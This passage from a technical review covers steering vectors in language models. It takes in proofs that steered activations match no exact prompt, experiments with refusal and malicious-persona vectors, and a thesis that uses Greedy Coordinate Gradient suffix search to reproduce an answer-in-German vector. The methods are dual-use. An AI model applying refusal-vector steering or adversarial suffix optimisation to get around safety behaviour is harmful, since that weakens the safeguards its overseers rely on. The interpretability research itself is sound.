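Adding a vector can even have the opposite effect from what its activating text suggests. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied difference-of-means vectors for the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. For one such vector in Qwen 2.5 14B, a randomly chosen wealth-seeking answer had a larger projection onto the vector than a randomly chosen answer without the trait 97% of the time. Yet adding more of this vector made the model less wealth-seeking.

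They found clear cases of this reversal for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts, which included refusal and truthfulness. They selected the three strongest cases for each combination, so the 45 vectors can't be used to estimate how common the reversal is. A second experiment suggests that it matters in practice. For each vector, they measured whether adding it made later attention heads respond as if the concept were present or absent, and they reversed the vector's sign if the heads responded as if it were absent. This improved an established steering method, which adds vectors to many heads at once, in 27 of 30 experiments.

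Torop and colleagues treat the response of the later heads as a symptom and don't claim to have explained the reversal. One possible explanation is that some heads detect a concept and then suppress it. A text search aimed at the wealth-seeking vector would probably return text about wanting money, and a reader would conclude that the vector makes the model greedier, when it makes the model less greedy. These vectors act on single heads, so the result may not hold for vectors added to the whole residual stream.

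Smaller mismatches are common, however. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that steered best. The best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. This supports the usual way of building steering vectors, but it also means the texts with the largest projections on such a vector needn't be the clearest examples of the concept.

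The size of the mismatch depends on the concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. For output format the angle was close to 0°, so text that activates the detecting direction should be a fair guide to the effect. For hallucination it was about 83°, so moving one unit along the detecting direction moves the model only about 0.12 units along the controlling one. An instruction such as "answer in German" seems closer to output format than to hallucination, so it is one of the more promising candidates for a readable inverse.

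## The proof that steered states have no exact prompt

Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces an activation exactly equal to a steered one. A failed search cannot establish this, because it may have missed a matching prompt. The title of their paper, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, refers to the function that maps a prompt to its activation. A surjective function reaches every point of its target space, but this function misses nearly all of them.

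### Isolated points in a continuous space

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many prompts exist, and they produce finitely many activations at any given layer. (The proof also works without a maximum length, because the set of prompts is still countable.) Activation space is continuous, so these natural activations are isolated points in it. Mishra and colleagues call the rest of the space "holes".

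Steering adds αv to an activation. The result is another natural activation only if αv is the difference between two natural activations. There are finitely many such differences, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equalling one of them.

Steering vectors used in practice are not random, however. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's own activations, so adding one might tend to produce an activation that some prompt also produces. This happens when the vector comes from a single pair of texts. If we subtract the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" and add the result to the activation for "Hate", we get the activation for "Love". The proof has to show that averaging over several texts prevents such matches.

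### One suitable setting of the weights is enough

Take a query s that we steer, a candidate prompt s′, and one token in each. Let θ stand for all the model's weights. Mishra and colleagues study the squared distance between the candidate's activation and the steered one:

g(θ) = ‖h(s′; θ) − h(s; θ) − αv(θ)‖²

The function g is the distance used in the injectivity proof, with the steering vector v added. Activations are real-analytic functions of the weights, and v is an average of differences between activations, so g is real-analytic too. Therefore g is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.

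*The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof of that last step. Near a zero of g where the slope is nonzero, the zeros form a thin surface with one dimension fewer than the space, like a curve in a plane. If the slope is also zero, some derivative of g is zero at that point with a nonzero slope, so the point lies on a thin surface of that derivative's zeros. Such a derivative must exist, because otherwise every coefficient of g's power series at that point would be zero and g would be the zero function. A countable collection of thin surfaces therefore contains all the zeros of g, and together these surfaces have no volume.

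The last step is to find one setting of the weights for which g isn't zero. For a random steering vector v this is easy, because v doesn't depend on the weights and we can set it to zero. That leaves the distance between two unsteered activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues had already found weights that make it nonzero.

A difference-of-means vector changes with the weights, so Mishra and colleagues construct suitable weights by hand. The simplest case compares tokens at different positions, say the fifth token of the query and the eighth of the candidate. They switch off all the layers and token embeddings, so that an activation depends only on the token's position. They give positions five and eight independent vectors P₅ and P₈, and set all other positions to zero. The steering vector is then a mixture of P₅ and P₈ that depends on how many of the contrasting texts end at each position.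 Steering turns P₅ into P₈ only if every text on the positive side has eight tokens and every text on the negative side has five. Texts in ordinary collections vary in length, so g isn't zero. When the two tokens are at the same position, the proof uses the token embeddings instead, or an attention head that carries an earlier difference forward.

The theorem requires at least two texts on each side, which excludes the "Love" and "Hate" vector. It also assumes that no position has the same token in every text on one side. Mishra and colleagues write that this holds for all practical sets, but many chat models put the same marker at the start of every prompt, which violates the assumption. The proof as written doesn't cover those models, though the theorem probably still holds for them, because the construction only has to avoid extreme cases like the one with five and eight tokens.

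The last theorem concerns a vector chosen deliberately to make the steered query's activations match those of a candidate prompt. At any one token, the difference between the two activations is always such a vector. Adding the same vector at the next token almost surely fails to produce a match, because the activations there differ by a different amount. Suppose activations were single numbers, 2 and then 5 in the query before steering, and 3 and then 9 in the candidate prompt. Adding 1 turns the 2 into 3, but it turns the 5 into 6 instead of 9.

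Each theorem covers one pair of prompts at a time, but the result holds for all prompts at once because a finite union of probability-zero events has probability zero. It also holds if a researcher chooses the contrasting texts after looking at the model, since there are finitely many sets of texts below any given size. The result still holds after training, by the argument that Nikolaou and colleagues used for injectivity.

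### Two wordings of one instruction fail the same test

Equality is a strict standard. By the injectivity theorem, "Answer in German" and "Please answer in German" almost surely have different activations, so neither prompt is an exact inverse of the other's activations. A steered state differs from every prompt's activations in the same sense, which is that they are not exactly equal.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches an extension of the injectivity proof from activations to next-token probabilities. The final conversion into probabilities is also real-analytic, so two different prompts almost never give exactly the same probabilities. A similar extension would presumably show that no prompt gives exactly the steered model's probabilities. A useful definition of a behavioural inverse therefore has to allow some difference, for example by requiring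 only that the answer be in German.

Mishra and colleagues sometimes state their result more strongly than this. One of their captions reads "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". But the theorems are about activations, and different activations can lead to the same text, so the proof doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same behavior. The proof does establish their more careful practical conclusion that the success of a steering vector doesn't by itself show that some prompt could do the same.

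### What the searches for a matching prompt found

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used a persona vector, which gives the model a malicious character, and a refusal vector, testing each on ten prompts. The persona prompts were questions such as "How would you design a justice system?" They added the persona vector at the middle layer, at strength 1 for Llama and Gemma and 2 for Qwen, because strength 2 turned the other two models' answers into garbage.

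SipIt reconstructs a prompt token by token from its activations. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. Nothing comes before the first token, so each token in the vocabulary has only one natural activation at that position. SipIt tried every token, and none produced an activation close to the steered one.

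They then picked the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original question exactly, and otherwise changed only a few tokens. The model answered these reconstructed prompts as it would without steering. Even at high steering strengths, the steered activations stayed closest to the original tokens.

Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that no other prompt can imitate the shift. Geometry alone would lead us to expect it, however. Let d be the difference between another token's activation and the original token's activation at the same position. The steered activation is closer to the other token only if

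α‖v‖ > ‖d‖ / (2 cos(v, d))

and never if the cosine is zero or negative. If the two tokens' activations are 20 apart and the cosine is 0.1, the added vector must be longer than 100, five times the distance between the tokens. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so few tokens come near the condition. The test also compares only prompts of the same length as the original. An instruction such as "answer in German" placed before the question is outside its reach.

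In a second test, which allowed longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 worked examples before the question. Each example paired a question with a steered model's answer. They report this test in most detail for the refusal vector. They fed the model the same question and steered answer with and without the examples, and measured how far its activations were from the steered ones.

The activations were closest with no examples. In Llama the distance grew clearly with more examples, even though 32 or 64 examples often changed the model's behaviour in the same way as the vector. In Qwen, Gemma and a version of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits, the distance hardly grew.

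The result for Llama is good evidence that similar behaviour doesn't require similar activations. It is weaker evidence that examples and steering work differently, because total distance also includes changes at right angles to v. Sixty-four examples change the topic, token positions and much else, so they could have moved the activations along v by exactly the right amount and still left them further from the target.

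Mishra and colleagues describe three more attempts, all preliminary:

- GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in the light of its results, typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and asked the model to repeat it. These prompts didn't reproduce the steered answer, and the activations didn't match.
- They put the whole steered answer into the prompt and asked Llama to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones.
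- They optimised a soft prefix of 1 to 15 free vectors for a particular question. Neither the best prefix nor its nearest real tokens reproduced the steered answer.

The copying test is the clearest example of behaviour matching when activations don't, because the text is identical. Its prompt isn't a useful inverse, though, because it contains the answer and wouldn't help with a new question.

### Free input vectors can reach every activation

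The theorems don't cover soft prefixes, and this one probably failed because of the search or because it had too few vectors. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers of the usual design are almost always surjective when the input vectors can be chosen freely. In such a transformer, every sequence of activations, including a steered one, has a sequence of input vectors that produces it without steering.

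The argument is short. Each part of a layer takes an input x, rescales it to a bounded length, applies some continuous function f, and adds the result to x. To get a target y we need an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, where LN is the rescaling. We can rewrite this as

x = y − f(LN(x))

Since LN(x) has bounded length, f(LN(x)) can't be longer than some number M. The right-hand side is then never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, which is the x we need. Stacking such parts keeps the property.

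As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained.

The result doesn't guarantee that a soft prefix can match a steering vector, because the free vectors would replace the embeddings of the question itself, and a prefix leaves those unchanged. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that their theorem doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, which consist of discrete tokens. Together, the two results show that the model's layers can produce any activation, but real tokens have too few embeddings to reach more than a small fraction of them.

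### How close a prompt could come

Most uses of an inverse prompt need only a close match, and the theorems allow a prompt whose activation is extremely close to the steered one. For comparison, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than six decimal places, yet there is always a six-place decimal within a millionth of it. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of whether such a prompt exists to future work.

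The proofs also treat activations as exact real numbers, so they leave open what rounding does. SipIt failed on the 4-bit version of Llama too, so rounding the weights didn't create a match there. Rounding the activations themselves can give different prompts the same activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number in the deepest layers at 4 bits.

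A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, illustrates how long a prompt might need to be to approximate a steered state. Suppose the steering changes we want to imitate fill a ball of radius 1, and we want a prompt within 0.1 of every point in it. In D dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 has 10⁻ᴰ times the volume of the unit ball, so covering the unit ball takes at least 10ᴰ prompts. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so we need at least 10²³⁰⁴ prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ⁿ strings of n tokens, so 5n must be at least 2,304, which requires at least 461 tokens.

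We need far fewer prompts if the later layers respond to only a few of those dimensions. If 20 matter, we need 10²⁰ prompts, and 4 tokens could be enough. Fluent text needs more tokens because fewer strings of any given length are fluent. The last column below assumes 100 sensible continuations at each position.

| Dimensions that matter | Tolerance | Minimum length, any tokens | Minimum length, fluent text |
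|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.1 | 461 | 1,152 |
| 2,304 | 0.5 | 139 | 347 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

These are lower bounds on the prompt length needed to cover every possible direction. Real prompts don't spread evenly through activation space, so 461 tokens might not be enough for some vectors, while three words might closely match others. A difference-of-means vector comes from the activations of real prompts, so it probably lies in a better-covered region than a random vector does. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many dimensions matter for a typical steering vector, which no one has measured.

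The steering method probably also affects how closely a prompt can match a steered state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares moving activations in a straight line with moving them along the curved surface where a model's natural activations lie. In four settings, steering along the surface produced smooth changes from one concept to the next. Straight-line steering took the outputs far from the model's usual behaviour. Steering along the surface should be easier to imitate with text, because it keeps activations near those that prompts produce.

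### Turning a prompt token into a displacement

Converting a prompt to a vector is easier than the reverse. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask when changing an existing token's activation has the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. They study a single attention head.

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, called their values. Suppose the last token of the question, t, has weight 3, and an added prompt token, p, has weight 1. A single token would have the same effect as the two together if its weight were 4 and its value were three-quarters t's value plus one-quarter p's value.

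Zhu and Zhu show how to turn t into such a token. They add the displacement

r = [aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)] (hₚ − hₜ) + cz

where hₜ and hₚ are the activations of the two tokens, and aₜ and aₚ are their weights. In the example, the first term moves t a quarter of the way towards p, which gives the right value. The second term uses a direction z that affects how much attention the token receives but not its value, and the number c brings the weight up to 4. The head's output is then exactly the same as with the added prompt token. The construction works whenever the reading token's attention responds to some such direction.

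The match is local because the weights depend on which token is reading, so a displacement built for one reader may not suit another. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match remains exact for a family of readers, and that outside this family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts and more steered tokens generally make this family smaller. In tests on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the errors tended to grow as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions. A layer also has many heads, and there may be no single displacement that works for all of them. Zhu and Zhu say that they don't establish equivalence for a full model.

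We also can't run the formula backwards to find a prompt. It starts from hₚ, the activation of a known prompt token. If we start from a steering vector instead, we have to find a token whose hₚ makes the formula produce that vector. Algebra might give a suitable hₚ, but it could be any vector, and there are only about 100,000 tokens to choose from when we add a single one. The chosen token would have to reproduce every number in the head's output, often more than a hundred of them. If the steering vector didn't come from that prompt, a match would be a coincidence. This is the same problem as in the non-surjectivity proof, but within a single attention head.

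Zhu and Zhu compared their constructed displacements with difference-of-means vectors for safe behaviour. They call the two highly correlated in the main text, but in the appendix they describe "partial directional alignment" and report positive cosine similarities at every layer they evaluated. The appendix's weaker description is safer to rely on. We'd expect some alignment, since both kinds of vector come from the effects of text.

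Zhu and Zhu also tested how long steering has to last. On five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, adding a vector only at the final prompt token, or at that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. One such vector still influenced the format of the final answer after long reasoning. This kind of steering is more like a prompt, because the model generates the rest of its response without further steering. It also leaves fewer steered activations for an inverse prompt to match. They didn't search for such prompts.

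### Prompts act strongly on some tokens and weakly on others

Even if we start from a good prompt, a fixed vector is a poor copy of the prompt's effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured a steering instruction's effect on each token. They had a model answer with the instruction in the prompt, ran it on the same answer without the instruction, and took the difference between the two activations at each token.

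When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, this effect was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same pattern with other traits and models. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it has a strong effect even at tokens where the prompt has almost none.

They measured the resulting mismatch as a fraction of the prompt's own effect, so a value of 1 is no better than not steering. With a constant vector added at one layer, the mismatch rose above 1 at that layer and fell below 1 in later layers, which seem to undo part of the unnatural change. A search that matches activations at the layer where the vector is added would therefore be trying to match the least prompt-like state in the run, and a later layer may be a better target.

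Heyman and Vandeputte trained a replacement that chooses a strength for each token:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v

Here λ(h) is a small function that takes the activation and returns zero or a positive number, trained so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. The table compares the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieves. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged over three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The vectors in every row except the first and last were trained to reproduce prompted activations.

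| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength chosen per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength chosen per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Choosing the steering strength for each token helps a lot when steering at one layer, but makes little difference when steering at all layers, where constant vectors also came fairly close to the prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model itself moves the constant contributions to the right tokens. So although prompts typically affect tokens unevenly, a steering method can get similar results without varying the strength per token.

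A steering vector's direction can be a problem as well as its strength. For several formatting instructions, training hardly reduced the mismatch, which suggests that no single direction captures what those instructions do. A steering vector would then capture only part of such an instruction's effect, and even a perfect inverse of the vector would differ from the original instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte also found that differently worded instructions for the same trait produce noticeably different activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, their best replacement matched a sycophancy prompt more closely than other wordings of that prompt did. The usual distance between such wordings would be a sensible tolerance for an approximate inverse, because few people would care about a smaller mismatch. The replacement reached this tolerance, but it used trained steering at every layer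 and imitated an existing prompt. Nobody has tested whether a prompt can come as close to an ordinary steering vector.

### Whether steering and examples both update beliefs

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) argues that prompts and steering vectors have much more in common than the non-surjectivity result suggests. It describes a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona the model might adopt. In this account, in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) adds evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence.

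In Bayesian reasoning, prior and evidence add up when we express them as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for the concept divided by the probability against it. This gives a simple formula:

log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

where b is the model's starting belief, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The exponent k is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues estimate a, b, γ and k from the model's behaviour.

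Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. If steering adds 3, nine examples are enough. Behaviour can change suddenly, because near even odds a small change in the number of examples or the amount of steering moves the probability a lot.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas and 1,000 yes/no questions for each. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples answered in character. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to switch the model to the persona (r = 0.97).

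If the formula is right, worked examples can be a behavioural inverse in a narrow sense. With the numbers above, an unsteered prompt with nine examples shifts the odds of a persona-like answer as much as the vector does without examples. A person can read each example, though the prompt demonstrates the effect instead of stating it.

The formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers, and it covers only concepts with two alternatives. It fails when the vector is too strong, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Matching the odds of "yes" on persona questions doesn't ensure that longer answers will be similar.

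Mishra and colleagues call the belief view a useful abstraction but deny that steering and in-context learning are equivalent inside the model. They cite their theorem and their finding that the distances grew with more examples. They also recall an earlier theory that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, which held in idealised settings but was hard to confirm in real language models.

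The formula is compatible with the theorem as a claim about behaviour, because two interventions can produce the same odds of "yes" from different activations, just as Llama copied the steered answer from different activations. The disagreement is over Bigelow and colleagues' further idea that examples and steering move the model's internal state towards the same concept direction. This requires only a similar shift along that direction, not equal activations. Mishra and colleagues measured total distance, which also counts everything else the examples change, so their test can't show whether the two shifts are similar. A direct test would measure how far the examples move activations along v, and whether that shift predicts the change in behaviour as well as the steering strength does.

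## Matching an answer-in-German vector with a string of tokens

The non-surjectivity theorem rules out a prompt that reproduces a steered state exactly, but not one that comes close. Batuhan Akar searched for close matches in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (August 2026). The main test case is a vector that makes a model answer in German. It is a good test case because we already know what a readable result would look like. Akar first tried Turkish, but the models' Turkish was too weak.

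### What the suffix has to match

Akar built four difference-of-means vectors from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. Each pair contained a question and answer in German and the same question and answer in English, and Akar recorded the activations near the end of the answer. Each vector comes from a different layer in the middle or later part of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, these are layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26.

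Chat models wrap every question in a template, so a few fixed tokens always stand between the end of the question and the start of the reply. Akar calls them filler tokens. The search method, ActGCG, runs the model on a question x, adds αv to the activations of the filler tokens at the four layers, and records the results as target activations. It then looks for a suffix s, a string placed after the question, that minimises

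L(s) = Σₗ Σₚ ‖aₗ,ₚ(x, s) − tₗ,ₚ‖²

Here tₗ,ₚ is the target for layer l and filler token p, and aₗ,ₚ(x, s) is the activation of the same token when the unsteered model reads the question followed by the suffix.

The filler tokens are a sensible place to compare the two runs. A suffix can't alter the activations of the question before it, so it could never match a vector added to the question, but it can influence the filler tokens that follow. The filler tokens are also the same for every question, unlike the tokens of the reply. Steering only the filler tokens may also be enough, as the short-span tests by Zhu and Zhu suggest.

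The loss is the unweighted sum of the squared distances at the four layers. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports that difference-of-means vectors generally get longer with depth. The same relative mismatch therefore adds more to the loss in a deeper layer, and the deepest of the four probably has the most influence on which tokens the search picks.

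The search is standard Greedy Coordinate Gradient with this loss, which does not reward fluent text. It starts from a string of x's 20 tokens long and runs for 250 steps. Each step tries 512 single-token swaps, for a total of 128,000 candidate strings per question.

Akar tested it on four small chat models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B) with 30 English prompts from Dolly that had not been used to build the vector. A language-detection program classified each reply as German or not, and replies that got stuck in repetition counted as failures. Nobody checked whether the German replies answered the question.

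### How often the suffixes produced German

The table gives the share of the 30 questions that got a German reply, with a separate suffix for each question and α = 2. A dash means Akar didn't run the test.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at the filler tokens | 90.0% | – | – | – |
| ActGCG suffix | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Suffix that aims for a fixed German phrase | 36.7% | 83.3% | – | – |
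| Suffix with a cosine loss, last prompt token | 40.0% | – | – | – |
| Suffix with a cosine loss, filler tokens | 53.3% | – | – | – |

On Gemma, the vector produced German for 27 of 30 questions and the suffixes did so for 26. With so few questions, the true rate for the suffixes could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%, so we can't tell which is better. But by this simple measure, strings of real tokens can do roughly what the vector does.

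The third row is the usual form of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with given words. Akar chose "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). A model replying in German would more likely start with the answer itself, so this target may be needlessly hard. Akar notes that other phrases might work better.

The cosine loss comes from an earlier method called SSR. It targets a chosen angle between the activation and the steering vector, and ignores the activation's length and its position in all other directions. Comparing the two losses therefore tests whether pointing an activation the right way is enough. With both losses computed on the filler tokens, matching the full target produced German for ten more of the 30 questions than the cosine loss did. That is a large gap, though it comes from one model.

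The steering strength, α, mattered a lot. Akar tried nine values between 0.4 and 5 on Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B, and α = 2 worked best. At α = 1, the suffixes reached only 53.3% on Gemma and 80.0% on Qwen3-1.7B. Stronger steering may be needed to compensate for steering only a few tokens. Zhu and Zhu describe conditions under which stronger steering at one token approximates weaker steering at several. Another possible reason is that the suffixes fall well short of their target, so doubling the target moves them about far enough.

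The results also varied between runs. On Gemma at α = 1, the rate was 53.3%, compared with 70.0% when the model's weights were stored at higher precision. Akar considers this gap within the normal variation between random seeds. Suffixes longer than 20 tokens took more computing time but improved the results little.

Putting the string before the question worked less well, with 60.0% at α = 2 and 66.7% at α = 3. A string in that position can influence the question's activations, so Akar also tried adding the vector to those activations and looking for a string that matched them too. The rate at α = 2 dropped to 33.3%. The 20 tokens then had to match many more activations, and the extra ones may matter less for the language of the reply.

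The distance to the target fell quickly for about 100 steps and then levelled off. But Akar measures progress against the starting row of x's and doesn't report the distance without a suffix, which an approximate inverse would have to beat. The suffixes are behavioural inverses if the only requirement is a reply in German, but without that figure we can't tell whether they are also approximate inverses.

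### One suffix for many questions

Akar repeated the search with the loss summed over 20 training questions, to find a string that inverts the vector rather than just one steered run. This produced one shared suffix per model, which Akar tested on 30 new questions.

| Model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 96.7% |

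The Llama suffix works on nearly everything. The other two lose about 15 points on new questions, so part of their effect probably depends on quirks of the training questions.

Akar then tested the suffixes on related models, again using the training questions. The Llama suffix produced German 95.0% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The Qwen suffix reached 95.0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60.0% on Qwen3-4B. The Gemma suffix reached 65.0% on Gemma-1.1-2B, but on Gemma-2-9B it produced German for only one question in 20.

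When Gurgurov and colleagues added "Respond in German." to questions for the larger Gemma, it scored 99.7 out of 100, so that model can answer in German when asked. The Gemma suffix evidently didn't work as a request for German on the larger model. It must have relied on something particular to the small model, which isn't what we'd want from a description of the vector.

### Soft suffixes and the way back to a vector

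To measure how much the restriction to real tokens worsens the match, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 free vectors and optimised them by gradient descent on the same loss. The table compares these soft suffixes with the token suffixes, again with one suffix per question.

| | Gemma-2-2B, α = 1 | Gemma-2-2B, α = 2 | Qwen3-1.7B, α = 1 | Qwen3-1.7B, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tokens | 53.3% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
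| Soft suffix | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 70.0% |

At α = 1 the soft suffixes do much better, and Akar concludes that the discrete search limits the token suffixes. In the last column, however, Qwen often returned an empty reply with the soft suffixes. Akar attributes this to a target too extreme for the model to turn into text, but the token suffixes were aimed at the same target and nearly always produced German.

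This supports the idea that the token suffixes move the activations less far along v than the steering vector does. If so, they succeed at α = 2 partly because they undershoot, which gives them roughly the effect of a weaker vector. Measuring how far each suffix moves the activations along v would be an easy way to check. Without that measurement, a German rate close to the vector's is only weak evidence that the activations match.

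These soft suffixes worked where the soft prefixes of Mishra and colleagues had failed, but Akar accepted any answer in German, while Mishra's group required the steered answer itself.

Akar also tried to read the soft suffixes by replacing each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary. The resulting strings produced no German replies. This is the rounding problem that Khashabi and colleagues had demonstrated with soft prompts.

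A further experiment went in the opposite direction, from suffix to vector. Akar took the 30 token suffixes for Gemma and recorded how each one changed the activations of the filler tokens at the four layers. Akar then used these changes as steering vectors in runs without a suffix.

| | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change over all 30 suffixes | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Change from the question's own suffix | 50.0% | 63.3% |

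The average probably does better because averaging cancels out the quirks of the 30 individual strings. Akar takes the result as support for the idea that suffixes and steering vectors are equivalent. That seems fair as a claim about behaviour for the average change.

The second row is a problem for a stricter reading. At α = 1, each question received exactly the change that its own suffix had caused, yet the success rate was only 50.0%, compared with 86.7% for the suffix itself. One likely reason is that a suffix stays in the prompt, where every token of the reply can attend to it directly. Some of its effect then bypasses the filler tokens, which are the only positions the loss compares.

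The way Akar added the changes may also matter. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that the difference between a prompted run and a plain one at a given layer includes everything the prompt has done up to that layer. So the change at layer 14 already includes what remains of the change at layer 10. Adding both counts part of the effect twice and puts the model in a state that the suffix never produced.

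### Rewriting the suffix halfway

Akar's most striking results come from trying to make the shared suffixes readable. After 125 of the 250 steps, a larger language model rewrote the current suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continued from that text. Graham and colleagues had also let a language model revise prompts during a search, but they kept a fluency penalty throughout, while Akar's loss had no such penalty.

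The rewriter was either GPT-5.5 or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In a variant, it rewrote the suffix only once, after the last step.

| Model | Rewriting | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.5, halfway | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B, halfway | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.5, at the end | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B, at the end | 0.0% |
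| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.5, halfway | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.5, at the end | 93.3% |

On Gemma, the halfway rewrite by GPT-5.5 gained seven questions out of 30. Each row comes from a single string and a single run, so some of this gain could be luck. The change on other models is too large to be luck. On Gemma-2-9B, the Gemma suffix worked for one question in 20 without rewriting and for all 30 after a halfway rewrite by either model.

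But the match with the steered activations hardly changed. The loss jumped when the new text came in, fell again as the search resumed, and ended at about the same level as without rewriting. Akar suggests that the restart may have helped the search explore new suffixes, but if the search had found better matches for the target, the final loss should have been clearly lower.

A simpler explanation is that the rewriter put a recognisable request into the string. If the half-finished suffix contained a fragment such as "Deutsch", a language model asked to make the string coherent might well turn it into a phrase about answering in German. If the later steps left the important word in place, the suffix would work on new questions and on larger models, as any plain request does. The suffix could work this way without bringing the activations closer to the target.

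Melamed and colleagues found that one token often accounts for most of an optimised prompt's effect, so a single surviving word might be enough to make the model answer in German. The thesis doesn't print any of the suffixes, so we can't check them for such a word. Deleting the tokens one at a time and measuring how often the model still answers in German would also identify it.

It also means there is no direct evidence that the final strings were readable, and they probably weren't. After the rewrite, the search ran for another 125 steps, enough to replace each of the 20 tokens about six times, and nothing in the search favored swaps that kept a sentence intact. Saini and colleagues ran a similar search with a fluency penalty and still damaged some of their starting sentences. For example, "Let's ensure absolute factual accuracy in the following statement:" turned into "obviously Do not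 not be have literal fact meaning-based", followed by a line break and "Answer".

The end-of-run rewrites are the only texts in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that were not changed after rewriting. One of them, for Llama-3.2-3B, produced German for 28 of the 30 new questions, one fewer than the raw suffix. This rewrite is the thesis's best candidate for a readable inverse. A fluent sentence about something else would be no more informative than gibberish, but if the text named German, then GPT-5.5 recovered the vector's meaning from a string that the search had found by matching activations alone.

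The rewrites for Gemma were less successful. A clear request to answer in German would probably have scored well above 70.0%, so GPT-5.5's rewrite may have captured only part of what the suffix was doing. Llama-3.1-8B's rewrite lost the effect completely, although a suffix it rewrote halfway through the search, at step 125, later reached 83.3%. Either that earlier rewrite happened to be better, or the resumed search restored the effect.

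### The plain instruction as a baseline

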